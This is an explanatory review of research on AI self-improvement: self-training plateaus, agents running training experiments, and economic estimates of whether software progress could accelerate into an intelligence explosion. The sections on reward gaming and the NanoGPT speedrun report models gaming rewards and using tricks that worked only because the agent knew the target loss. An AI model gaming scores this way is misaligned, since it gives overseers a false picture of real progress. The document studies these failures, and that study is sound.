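Self-training works because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. Similarly, suppose a model gets a question right on 40 percent of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer will usually be the most common answer among 16 attempts, and training on it makes each attempt more reliable.

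The model can gain only while the answers it selects are better than the ones it ordinarily gives. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how this difference closes. They measure how uncertain the model is about its answers, so lower numbers are better. S is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, V is the uncertainty of the best answer the model picks from several of its own, and the gap G is S − V. In simplified form, each round of training has these effects:

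fall in S = a × G

fall in V = b × G

The constant a is larger than b, so ordinary answers catch up with selected ones. The gap shrinks by the same fraction each round, and so do the gains. Suppose S starts at 100 and V at 60, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1:

| Rounds completed | S (ordinary answer) | V (selected answer) | Gap | Fall in S during the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | – |
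| 1 | 88 | 56 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 52.8 | 25.6 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 46.6 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Limit | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The limit depends heavily on how well the model judges answers at the start. If V had started at 80, S would have levelled off at 70. If a and b were equal, the gap would never close and the gains would not shrink. The plateau therefore follows from the assumption that models improve at answering faster than at judging. Sun and colleagues did not derive that assumption from how neural networks learn.

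The paper's experiments fit the assumption. Over ten rounds, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 30 to 45 percent on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems and from 73 to 89 percent on the easier one, though these were the same problems it practised on. Its uncertainty closely followed the predicted curve. In another test, a model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved only about a ninth as fast as a version that hadn't, which suggests that reinforcement learning uses up much of the same gap.

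### How soon the gains stop

Several experiments have run self-training long enough for it to level off. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had one copy of a model write requests that require software tools, while another copy learned to fulfil them. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own answers to mathematics problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another learns to give its own most common answer.

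In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that does have outside help. In each round, training moves the model away from its own previous answers and towards a fixed set of reference answers.

| Experiment | Weights | Average score before and after three rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acikgoz and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 15 → 31 | Flat or slightly worse, up to round 5 |
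| Same | 1.5 billion | 25 → 48 | Flat or slightly worse, up to round 5 |
| Same | 3 billion | 44 → 49 | Still improving at round 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 37.1 → 40.3 | Little gain, or a loss |
| Same | 7 billion | 45.3 → 50.6 | Little gain, or a loss |
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion | 63.2 → 66.7 | Flat up to round 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion | No figures given | Peak at round 4, decline from round 9 to 15 |

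The successive gains in Li and colleagues' experiment were 2.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points. Their theory predicts a plateau, because a model that imitates fixed answers stops improving once it matches them.

Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that larger models take longer to level off. The evidence is weak, since their 3-billion-weight model gained only about 5 points in three rounds, and the 7-billion-weight model in the table stopped improving after three rounds. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. The number of rounds means little by itself, because a round can be any length. In *Tool-R0*, a round was 50 training steps on 2,000 tasks.

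The gains before the plateau can still be valuable. The 1.5-billion-weight model in *Tool-R0* scored higher than copies of the same model trained on four existing collections of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. The best of those copies averaged 46 percent.

Researchers disagree about why the gains stop. There are at least four plausible causes, and several can operate in the same run.

### Running out of new information

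If a new model only learns to imitate the old one, it can at best become a copy. Training on only the better answers can improve the model, but once it reliably produces the answers it would select, another round adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues tried to detect this directly. After each round they trained a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. By round 3 they were no harder, which suggested that the loop had stopped producing anything new. Accuracy peaked one round later and began to fall six rounds later. Four common warning signs, including the variety of wording, did not predict the decline. However, the new measure would also count nonsense as new information, because nonsense is hard to predict.

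Useful examples can run short even when the judging is perfect. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models practise medical exam questions and kept only the solutions that matched an answer key. A model with 7 billion weights failed all ten attempts on over 500 of about 8,300 questions, so the training data contained mostly problems it could already solve. Some failed attempts had reached the right answer before going astray, so the researchers cut them off at that point and kept them. They also removed repetitive solutions. Together these changes raised average scores by up to 10.9 points, but the method needs the answer key.

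### Errors in judging

When a model judges its own answers, it tends to make the same mistakes in judging as in answering. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that rewards based on a model's confidence give too much credit to its most confident mistakes. Training then makes those mistakes more likely.

The problem remains when a different model is the judge, because a model that trains on a judge's verdicts will learn the judge's faults. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons designed to test whether length, formatting or a confident tone would mislead them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent, when guessing would give about 50 percent. Explicit marking criteria raised this to between 64 and 84 percent. The error rate on ordinary answers should be lower, since these comparisons were deliberately hard.

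### Gaming the reward

Reward gaming means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues cite a study of learned judges in which the true quality of answers rose at first and then fell as training kept raising the score.

A model that writes problems can also game its reward. R-Zero uses this formula:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. The reward is highest when half of them agree, which is meant to favour problems the solver can only just manage. But a question with two natural readings can also split the answers evenly, and it then gets the highest reward even though the solver learns nothing from it. The problem-setter could also earn a high reward by copying one successful problem many times, so R-Zero subtracts a penalty for similar problems. According to research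 that Chen and colleagues review, problem-setters still tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that satisfy the reward, so the solver gets too little useful practice.

In *Tool-R0*, the solver's average score was 6 points lower when Acikgoz and colleagues stopped training the problem-setter. Using the same weights for both roles lowered it by 17 points, probably because the two kinds of training interfered with each other. Gaming may not explain the plateau in that experiment, because the tasks became harder without becoming less coherent, although the solver itself rated their coherence.

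### Loss of variety

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety or accuracy when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. It can happen without any mistakes in judging, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show with a simple calculation. They measure variety as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the last one, then on average:

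variety in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × variety now

With samples of 100, about 37 percent of the variety remains after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, because an output that happens to be missing from a sample can never come back.

This effect would be very slow with millions of samples, though real models also add their own distortions. Chen and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* which found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare content and degenerate. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original data and adding generated text to it.

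Keeping old text does not ensure that a model will invent varied new problems. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and lower for two other leading models. Drawing on a varied set of existing tasks raised the estimate to 29.1 in the best set-up.

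### What the impossibility results assume

Some theorists argue that self-training cannot lead to unlimited improvement at all. Chen and colleagues summarise Zenil's earlier result as saying that a system must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. Zenil and colleagues' current version corrects this as too strong. In their simplest model, each generation is a mixture:

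new model = s × outside data + (1 − s) × old model

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − s. If s is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps approaching zero even though the share of outside data also approaches zero. If s falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size. Whether the error disappears therefore depends on the total amount of correction over time. The corrected result thus rules out much less, mainly the idea that a model can improve just by reproducing its own output.

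Zenil and colleagues also discuss the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. A model cannot work out the melting point of an unfamiliar metal by thinking if nothing it has learned bears on the question. But it can work out what its existing information implies. The factors of a large number depend only on that number, yet finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. Much of mathematics is like this, so the theorem still allows a model to improve a great deal by thinking.

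Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a different limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. No procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. This is similar to the classic result that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, and an AI can still find particular changes that help without being able to assess every change.

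Zhang and colleagues also hypothesize that sustained self-improvement may require a system to have, and be able to use, a sufficiently complete description of itself. They say their theorems alone do not show that current models fail to meet this requirement.

### Where outside information comes from

A training loop can generate all of its own material without being closed. When a program learns a game by playing itself, the rules still determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof even if the model is confident in it, and a timer can show whether rewritten code runs faster. Zenil and colleagues say such systems are not counterexamples to their argument, because something other than the model determines what counts as success. They add that some leading AI systems are no longer purely statistical language models.

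The quality of the check seems to matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by running and testing code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use the more reliable checks, though they describe this as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

Even a little outside information can help. In one study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. A single outside check in the third round made that amount rise again.

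Outside information helps only if it is better than what the model already has. Sun and colleagues added a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to the self-training of a model with 3 billion weights. The smaller model scored 52.5 percent on the harder mathematics problems, compared with 49.2 percent after self-training alone. On the easier problems, where its own selected answers were initially at least as good as DeepSeek-V3's, the additions lowered its score from 88.7 to 87.9 percent.

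Even with a reliable check, progress may not be steady. Chen and colleagues describe coding experiments in which the reward came from a test of correctness, yet the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Training itself can be unstable, so developers have to watch for collapses and keep earlier versions of the model.

The impossibility results therefore limit a model that learns only from its own output, not an AI that can test its ideas. An agent that changes a training method and measures the result learns something it could not have known for certain beforehand. How fast it learns depends on how long these experiments take and how well it chooses them.

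Choosing which ideas to test is still difficult. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the 1,099 research proposals they assessed. An AI researcher with the same bias would use many of its experiments to test ideas that a better judge would reject.

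## What happens when AI agents run the experiments?

A poor judge of research ideas can still make progress if each test is cheap. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised this approach with autoresearch, a short program that puts a coding agent in charge of improving a small language model. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code, for example by changing a setting or the design of a layer.
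2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, undoes it if not, and starts again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because the score is a single number that either improved or did not. The time limit also stops any one failure from using much compute.

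Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 edits that shortened training. Together, the edits sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that the successful edits were mostly small adjustments, including new settings for the optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes) and even new random seeds. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements when tuning the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

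The new seeds are a warning sign, because a seed changes only the randomness in a run. Training the same code twice gives slightly different scores, so an agent that keeps every edit with a better score will keep some that did nothing. According to *Rehearse* (2026), as an agent's successes accumulate, it also commits more firmly to its next idea while its judgement becomes less reliable. The paper's remedy is to have a judge rank the proposed edits before any training, using records of similar attempts, and to test only the most promising one in a training run.

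### Why the gains differ so much between tasks

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents three tasks with fixed budgets. Each agent specialised in one part of the training code, such as the optimiser or the data. Once a run had started, no human chose an experiment or repaired a failure.

| Task | Measure | Start | End | Change | Experiments | Improvements |
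|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Prediction error | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Score on language tests | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time in seconds | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

The percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things, but most of the contrast probably comes from how much room for improvement each starting point had.

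Parameter Golf is a public contest in which entrants have ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The agents started from a leading entry. People had already cut the error from 1.2244 to 1.0810, and the agents' further cut was only 6 percent as large.

In NanoChat, by contrast, the agents started from a standard public recipe that nobody had tuned for the test. One agent noticed that some layers were using slow code and switched them all to a faster version. Later agents used the time this saved to train on more text, raising the target from 12 to 130 tokens per weight. More than half of the total gain came from a single experiment that increased the amount of text. The 38.7 percent therefore largely reflects training on much more text within the time limit, rather than learning more from each token.

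In the image-recognition task, CIFAR-10, the trained model had to classify 96 percent of pictures correctly, so many faster versions failed. The agents removed unnecessary checks from training and shortened the run, then adjusted the early phase of training to recover the lost accuracy.

Returns diminished quickly in Parameter Golf. The first 200 experiments lowered the error by 0.73 percent, and the next 700 brought the total reduction to only 0.81 percent. Agents also did much better when they shared a record of earlier experiments. When Ning and colleagues hid those results, the agents found 3 improvements in 200 attempts instead of 16, and none in the last 125. They also proposed changes that broke the time limit for testing in 61.5 percent of attempts, compared with 19 percent when they could see the record.

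### A ten-week project

This kind of loop suits experiments that take minutes. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) tried it on a slower problem in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They asked one agent to design an image-recognition model without the usual mechanism for relating different parts of a picture. The agent ran one experiment at a time, and a typical training run took two and a half hours. About 100 experiments took ten weeks.

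Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent. The agent's first idea, adding a standard kind of layer that the starting design lacked, accounted for 79.5 percent of the gain. Progress then slowed. In one stretch of 29 experiments, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

The success rate recovered to 38 percent after the researchers let the agent search the literature and rewrite the model's code more freely. Code changes rose from 5 to 76 percent of its proposals, although the underlying language model was the same. Each success still added only about 0.19 points. The researchers had changed several things at once, so the cause of the recovery is uncertain.

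The agent stalled again on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, where 18 experiments produced two improvements worth 0.26 points in total. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule of keeping an edit only if the score improves. Under this rule, if an idea needs three changes before the score improves, the agent abandons it after the first.

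### The NanoGPT speedrun

To compare agents with people, researchers need a task that people have already worked hard on and documented. One such task is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants publish their code, so each new record builds on the last.

The NanoGPT speedrun record stood at 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. METR reports that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

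Much of this speedup came from catching up with known research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to borrowed techniques, 3-fold to adaptations of existing work and 1.6-fold to inventions, which multiply to roughly the total. Inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records and, as the easy borrowing ran out, a third of the later ones. The one in the first 20 was Muon, an optimiser that cut training time by 21 percent and that developers have since used in far larger models.

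Four of the 77 records, or about 5 percent, credit an AI agent, each time alongside a human. Cunningham and Shetty put the speedups from two of these records at about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. In another, the agent found that the program had not been applying one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR considers all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a random sample of recent human records. The contest's history leaves out failed attempts and has little information on how closely people directed the agents, so the 5 percent share is weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

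### What agents achieve for the money

METR next estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants said in interviews that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together sped up training by 9.8 percent. That is 14 hours for each 1 percent. A language model's estimates for all the records, corrected to match the interviews, came to about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

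The effort required stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, even though the contestants said good ideas were getting harder to find. But the figure leaves out some of the work, such as the additional 500 hours or so that one contestant spent over the year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others.

METR used this price to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. A developer who can use both should switch to people before reaching the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would buy more improvement from people than from the agent.

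In mid-2026 METR had six models work on the speedrun, starting from record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments. METR then ran the agents' code many more times to remove lucky results. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1 percent, with a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made a gain of about 1.5 percent, with a horizon of $3,300. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4 percent gain.

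Only part of the real gain was useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent devised after timing each step of training. The rejected changes included tricks that worked only because the agent knew the exact loss it had to reach.

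The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If people needed $1,000 for each 1 percent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120; at $10,000, it would be $14,400. Experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the agents' spending in most runs, probably because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would change the horizons much, since the agents' progress had slowed well before the money ran out.

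### The apple-picking model

If an agent gets more than people do from the first $1,000, it may seem that a developer could simply run it again and again. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. In symbols:

share of improvements left = L × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − L) × e^(−hH)

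L is the share of improvements that agents can find. H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast as people do, with h = 0.1 and a = 1 per $1,000. The table shows the share that people and the agent would each find alone.

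| Budget | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| $3,000 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| $4,000 | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. Doubling the agent's budget from $2,000 to $4,000 adds less than 4 points, because the second run searches branches where the first left few improvements to find. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on the agent and the rest on people. With a budget of $10,000, this plan finds 67 percent of the improvements, only slightly more than people would find alone.

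A stronger AI has a higher L. When a developer releases one, the new AI quickly makes the improvements that have just come within reach, then stalls as the previous one did. People meanwhile still remove the same fraction of what is left for each dollar spent. The model therefore predicts a series of one-time jumps, whereas many other models of AI research assume that better AI makes progress permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice, because companies release new AIs often and keep improving the harnesses around them.

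The jumps can compound if the task is AI research, because each improvement may extend the next model's reach. Suppose 10 points of extra reach uncover enough improvements to give the next model another 12. The following steps are 14.4 points, then 17.3, and progress accelerates as long as the branches stay equally full of improvements. If 10 points lead to only 5, the gains shrink with each step, as in Chalmers's example. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach, which Cunningham and Shetty do not estimate. They describe this part of their work as only a proof of concept.

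### Does the evidence fit?

METR draws three testable predictions from the model:

- Agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. An agent that kept pace with people however much anyone spent would have outgrown the model.
- Earlier work by people does not change how well agents do relative to people. If agents fell further behind on code that people had optimised for longer, the model would be wrong.
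- Earlier work by agents does make them do worse relative to people. The model would fail if a second run, starting where the first had stopped, gained just as much.

The first prediction has the most evidence. In RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks that both human experts and agents attempted, agents outperformed people on short time budgets but fell behind on long ones. METR found the same pattern in 2026, although the budget at which people overtook agents had risen from zero for the older models to a few thousand dollars for the newer ones.

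Some newer models make much better use of a long budget. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun in which contestants reduce the number of training steps instead of the time. The agents had no internet access and started from 3,290 steps. The human record at the time was 2,600. The table shows the results for four of the models.

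| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Length of best run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Prime Intellect extended only the promising runs, so the first column gives the fairest comparison. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next week or so. Its returns diminished, but it did not hit the firm ceiling that the apple-picking model predicts.

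The models mostly found similar ideas, and the best models did better because they ran experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests with several seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the code had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the score worse separately but better together, which it would have missed if it had kept only changes that improved the score on their own.

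This weakens the old pattern but doesn't show that it has ended. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and Fable 5 was still short of the human record when its run ended. Prime Intellect did not estimate the cost of the human work, so nobody can calculate Fable 5's expenditure horizon from these results. A stronger test would start a model like Fable 5 from the current record and compare it with people who had the same budget.

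Two other results suggest that an agent's reach is less fixed than it is in the model. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs on the same version of the contest. They reached about 3,040 steps before people overtook them with a record of 2,990. Building on the new human methods, the agents then got down to 2,930 and 2,950. When the researchers required them to use only new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline. Human discoveries can evidently bring more apples within an agent's reach, a possibility that Cunningham and Shetty leave out of their equations.

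The ten-week project also recovered from a stall without a stronger model, after the agent got better tools. Cunningham and Shetty allow for this, since they say a stalled agent needs either a stronger model or a better harness. But allowing for both makes their theory harder to refute, because almost any recovery could count as an increase in reach. A fair test would have to keep the tools fixed and measure the agent's reach before the run, rather than infer it from where progress stopped.

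The share within agents' reach probably also varies across areas of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and harnesses, where tests are quick and cheap, and less well at pretraining, where tests are slow and expensive. Some quick tests lead to valuable improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, made an important piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models run 23 percent faster.

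## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

A speedup like AlphaEvolve's lets the same chips do more research, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. AI research would keep accelerating on its own only if the first effect outweighed the second. Economists compare the two with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies.

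### The Jones growth law

The equation relates the pace of progress to how far a field has already come and how much work is going into it:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, it grows half as fast for the same effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. Twice as many would double the pace if λ were 1, but economists usually expect λ to be lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

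Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays at a steady percentage rate if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, with the threshold at r = 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the equation also predicts infinite efficiency in finite time when r is above 1. It adds that the derivation leaves out experiments, and that the loop would be weaker if progress depended on them and they did not get much cheaper.

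For example, suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency, A, doubles every four months at first. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting value. Since 1,024 to the power 0.1 is 2, a gap of 0.1 between λ and β changes the pace by a factor of two by that point.

| λ | r | Time for the first ten doublings | Doubling time at that point | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 29 months | 2 months | 14 months |
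| 0.5 | 1.0 | 40 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 58 months | 8 months | 115 months |

The three cases eventually diverge widely, but they would be hard to distinguish during the first few doublings. The value of r alone also doesn't determine how strong the effect is. If β were 0.25 and λ were 0.3, r would still be 1.2, but the pace would double after twenty doublings instead of ten.

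More intuitively, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. Each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would finish within 8 months.

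Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress still accelerates as long as each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

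### Falling productivity in chips and the wider economy

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. If both grow at steady rates, the effects of A and E in the Jones law must cancel out, which gives a simple formula:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the progress it produced across a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

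For the US economy, the returns look low. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate was about 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones law to the same data with a method that allows for random fluctuations and got about 0.25, which means that productivity doubles once for every four doublings of effort.

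However, the data provide little evidence that research effort affects productivity. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, in which case adding researchers would make no difference. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones for estimating β and λ separately. Estimating r therefore requires assuming that research drives growth, which is reasonable, but the estimate is then only as good as the measure of research.

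For computer chips, r is far above 1, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which makes r about 5. Forethought cites an earlier analysis by Davidson that puts r at around 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though these estimates may be somewhat too high.

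### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that falling research productivity is a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are warier and live in deeper water. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

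AI researchers would face this difficulty too, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it. Thorstad accepts that the difficulty may not prevent a modest advance. But even a slow decline in productivity adds up over the many rounds of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion would need.

The usual reply to his pond analogy is that improvements do get harder to find, but in a self-improvement loop each one also adds research capacity. The number of people studying drugs or crops did not rise automatically with each discovery, so those cases show that β is positive but not that λ is smaller than β. In the example with the papers, productivity falls even in the version that accelerates, because each doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last.

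Thorstad knows that defenders of an intelligence explosion already build diminishing returns into their models. He asks for strong evidence that growth would stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. This part of the objection is harder to answer, because we cannot tell from a past value of r how long it will last. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is presumably a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above human ability.

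He also points out that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to call a machine with a thousand times the computing power a thousand times as intelligent. It is less relevant to whether the loop would accelerate, because doubling efficiency still doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, whatever happens to their test scores.

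*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI abilities enough to matter for safety.

### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI research than crops or drugs are, and the best data on it come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for over a decade. Its developers record how much each version gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. They also know how much Elo the program gains from extra computing time, so Erdil and colleagues could convert Elo gains into efficiency gains, with about 99 points equal to one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

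Researchers estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39 from 255 measurements of efficiency, which gives an r of 0.83. If those values held for AI research on fixed chips, the pace of improvement would fall by a little under half during a thousandfold improvement. The standard error of r is 0.15, so its true value could easily be slightly above 1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4. That is too high by a factor of almost three, because this method works only when both have settled into steady growth.

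The data on other fields are much poorer. For each of the other four fields in this table, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | – | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
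| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The range for chess assumes that the error follows a normal distribution. For the other fields, the researchers started with a very broad assumption, a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, then updated it on a single observation. They cannot check whether the Jones law fits these fields, so Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. It considers the results as a whole consistent with a software intelligence explosion but not strong evidence for one.

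The threshold applies to the cost of running AI researchers, but the vision figure is about the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure is about sample efficiency. An r above 1 in those fields therefore does not directly meet the condition.

Eth and Davidson started from these estimates and added one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with a lot of skepticism, and the same method went wrong for chess.

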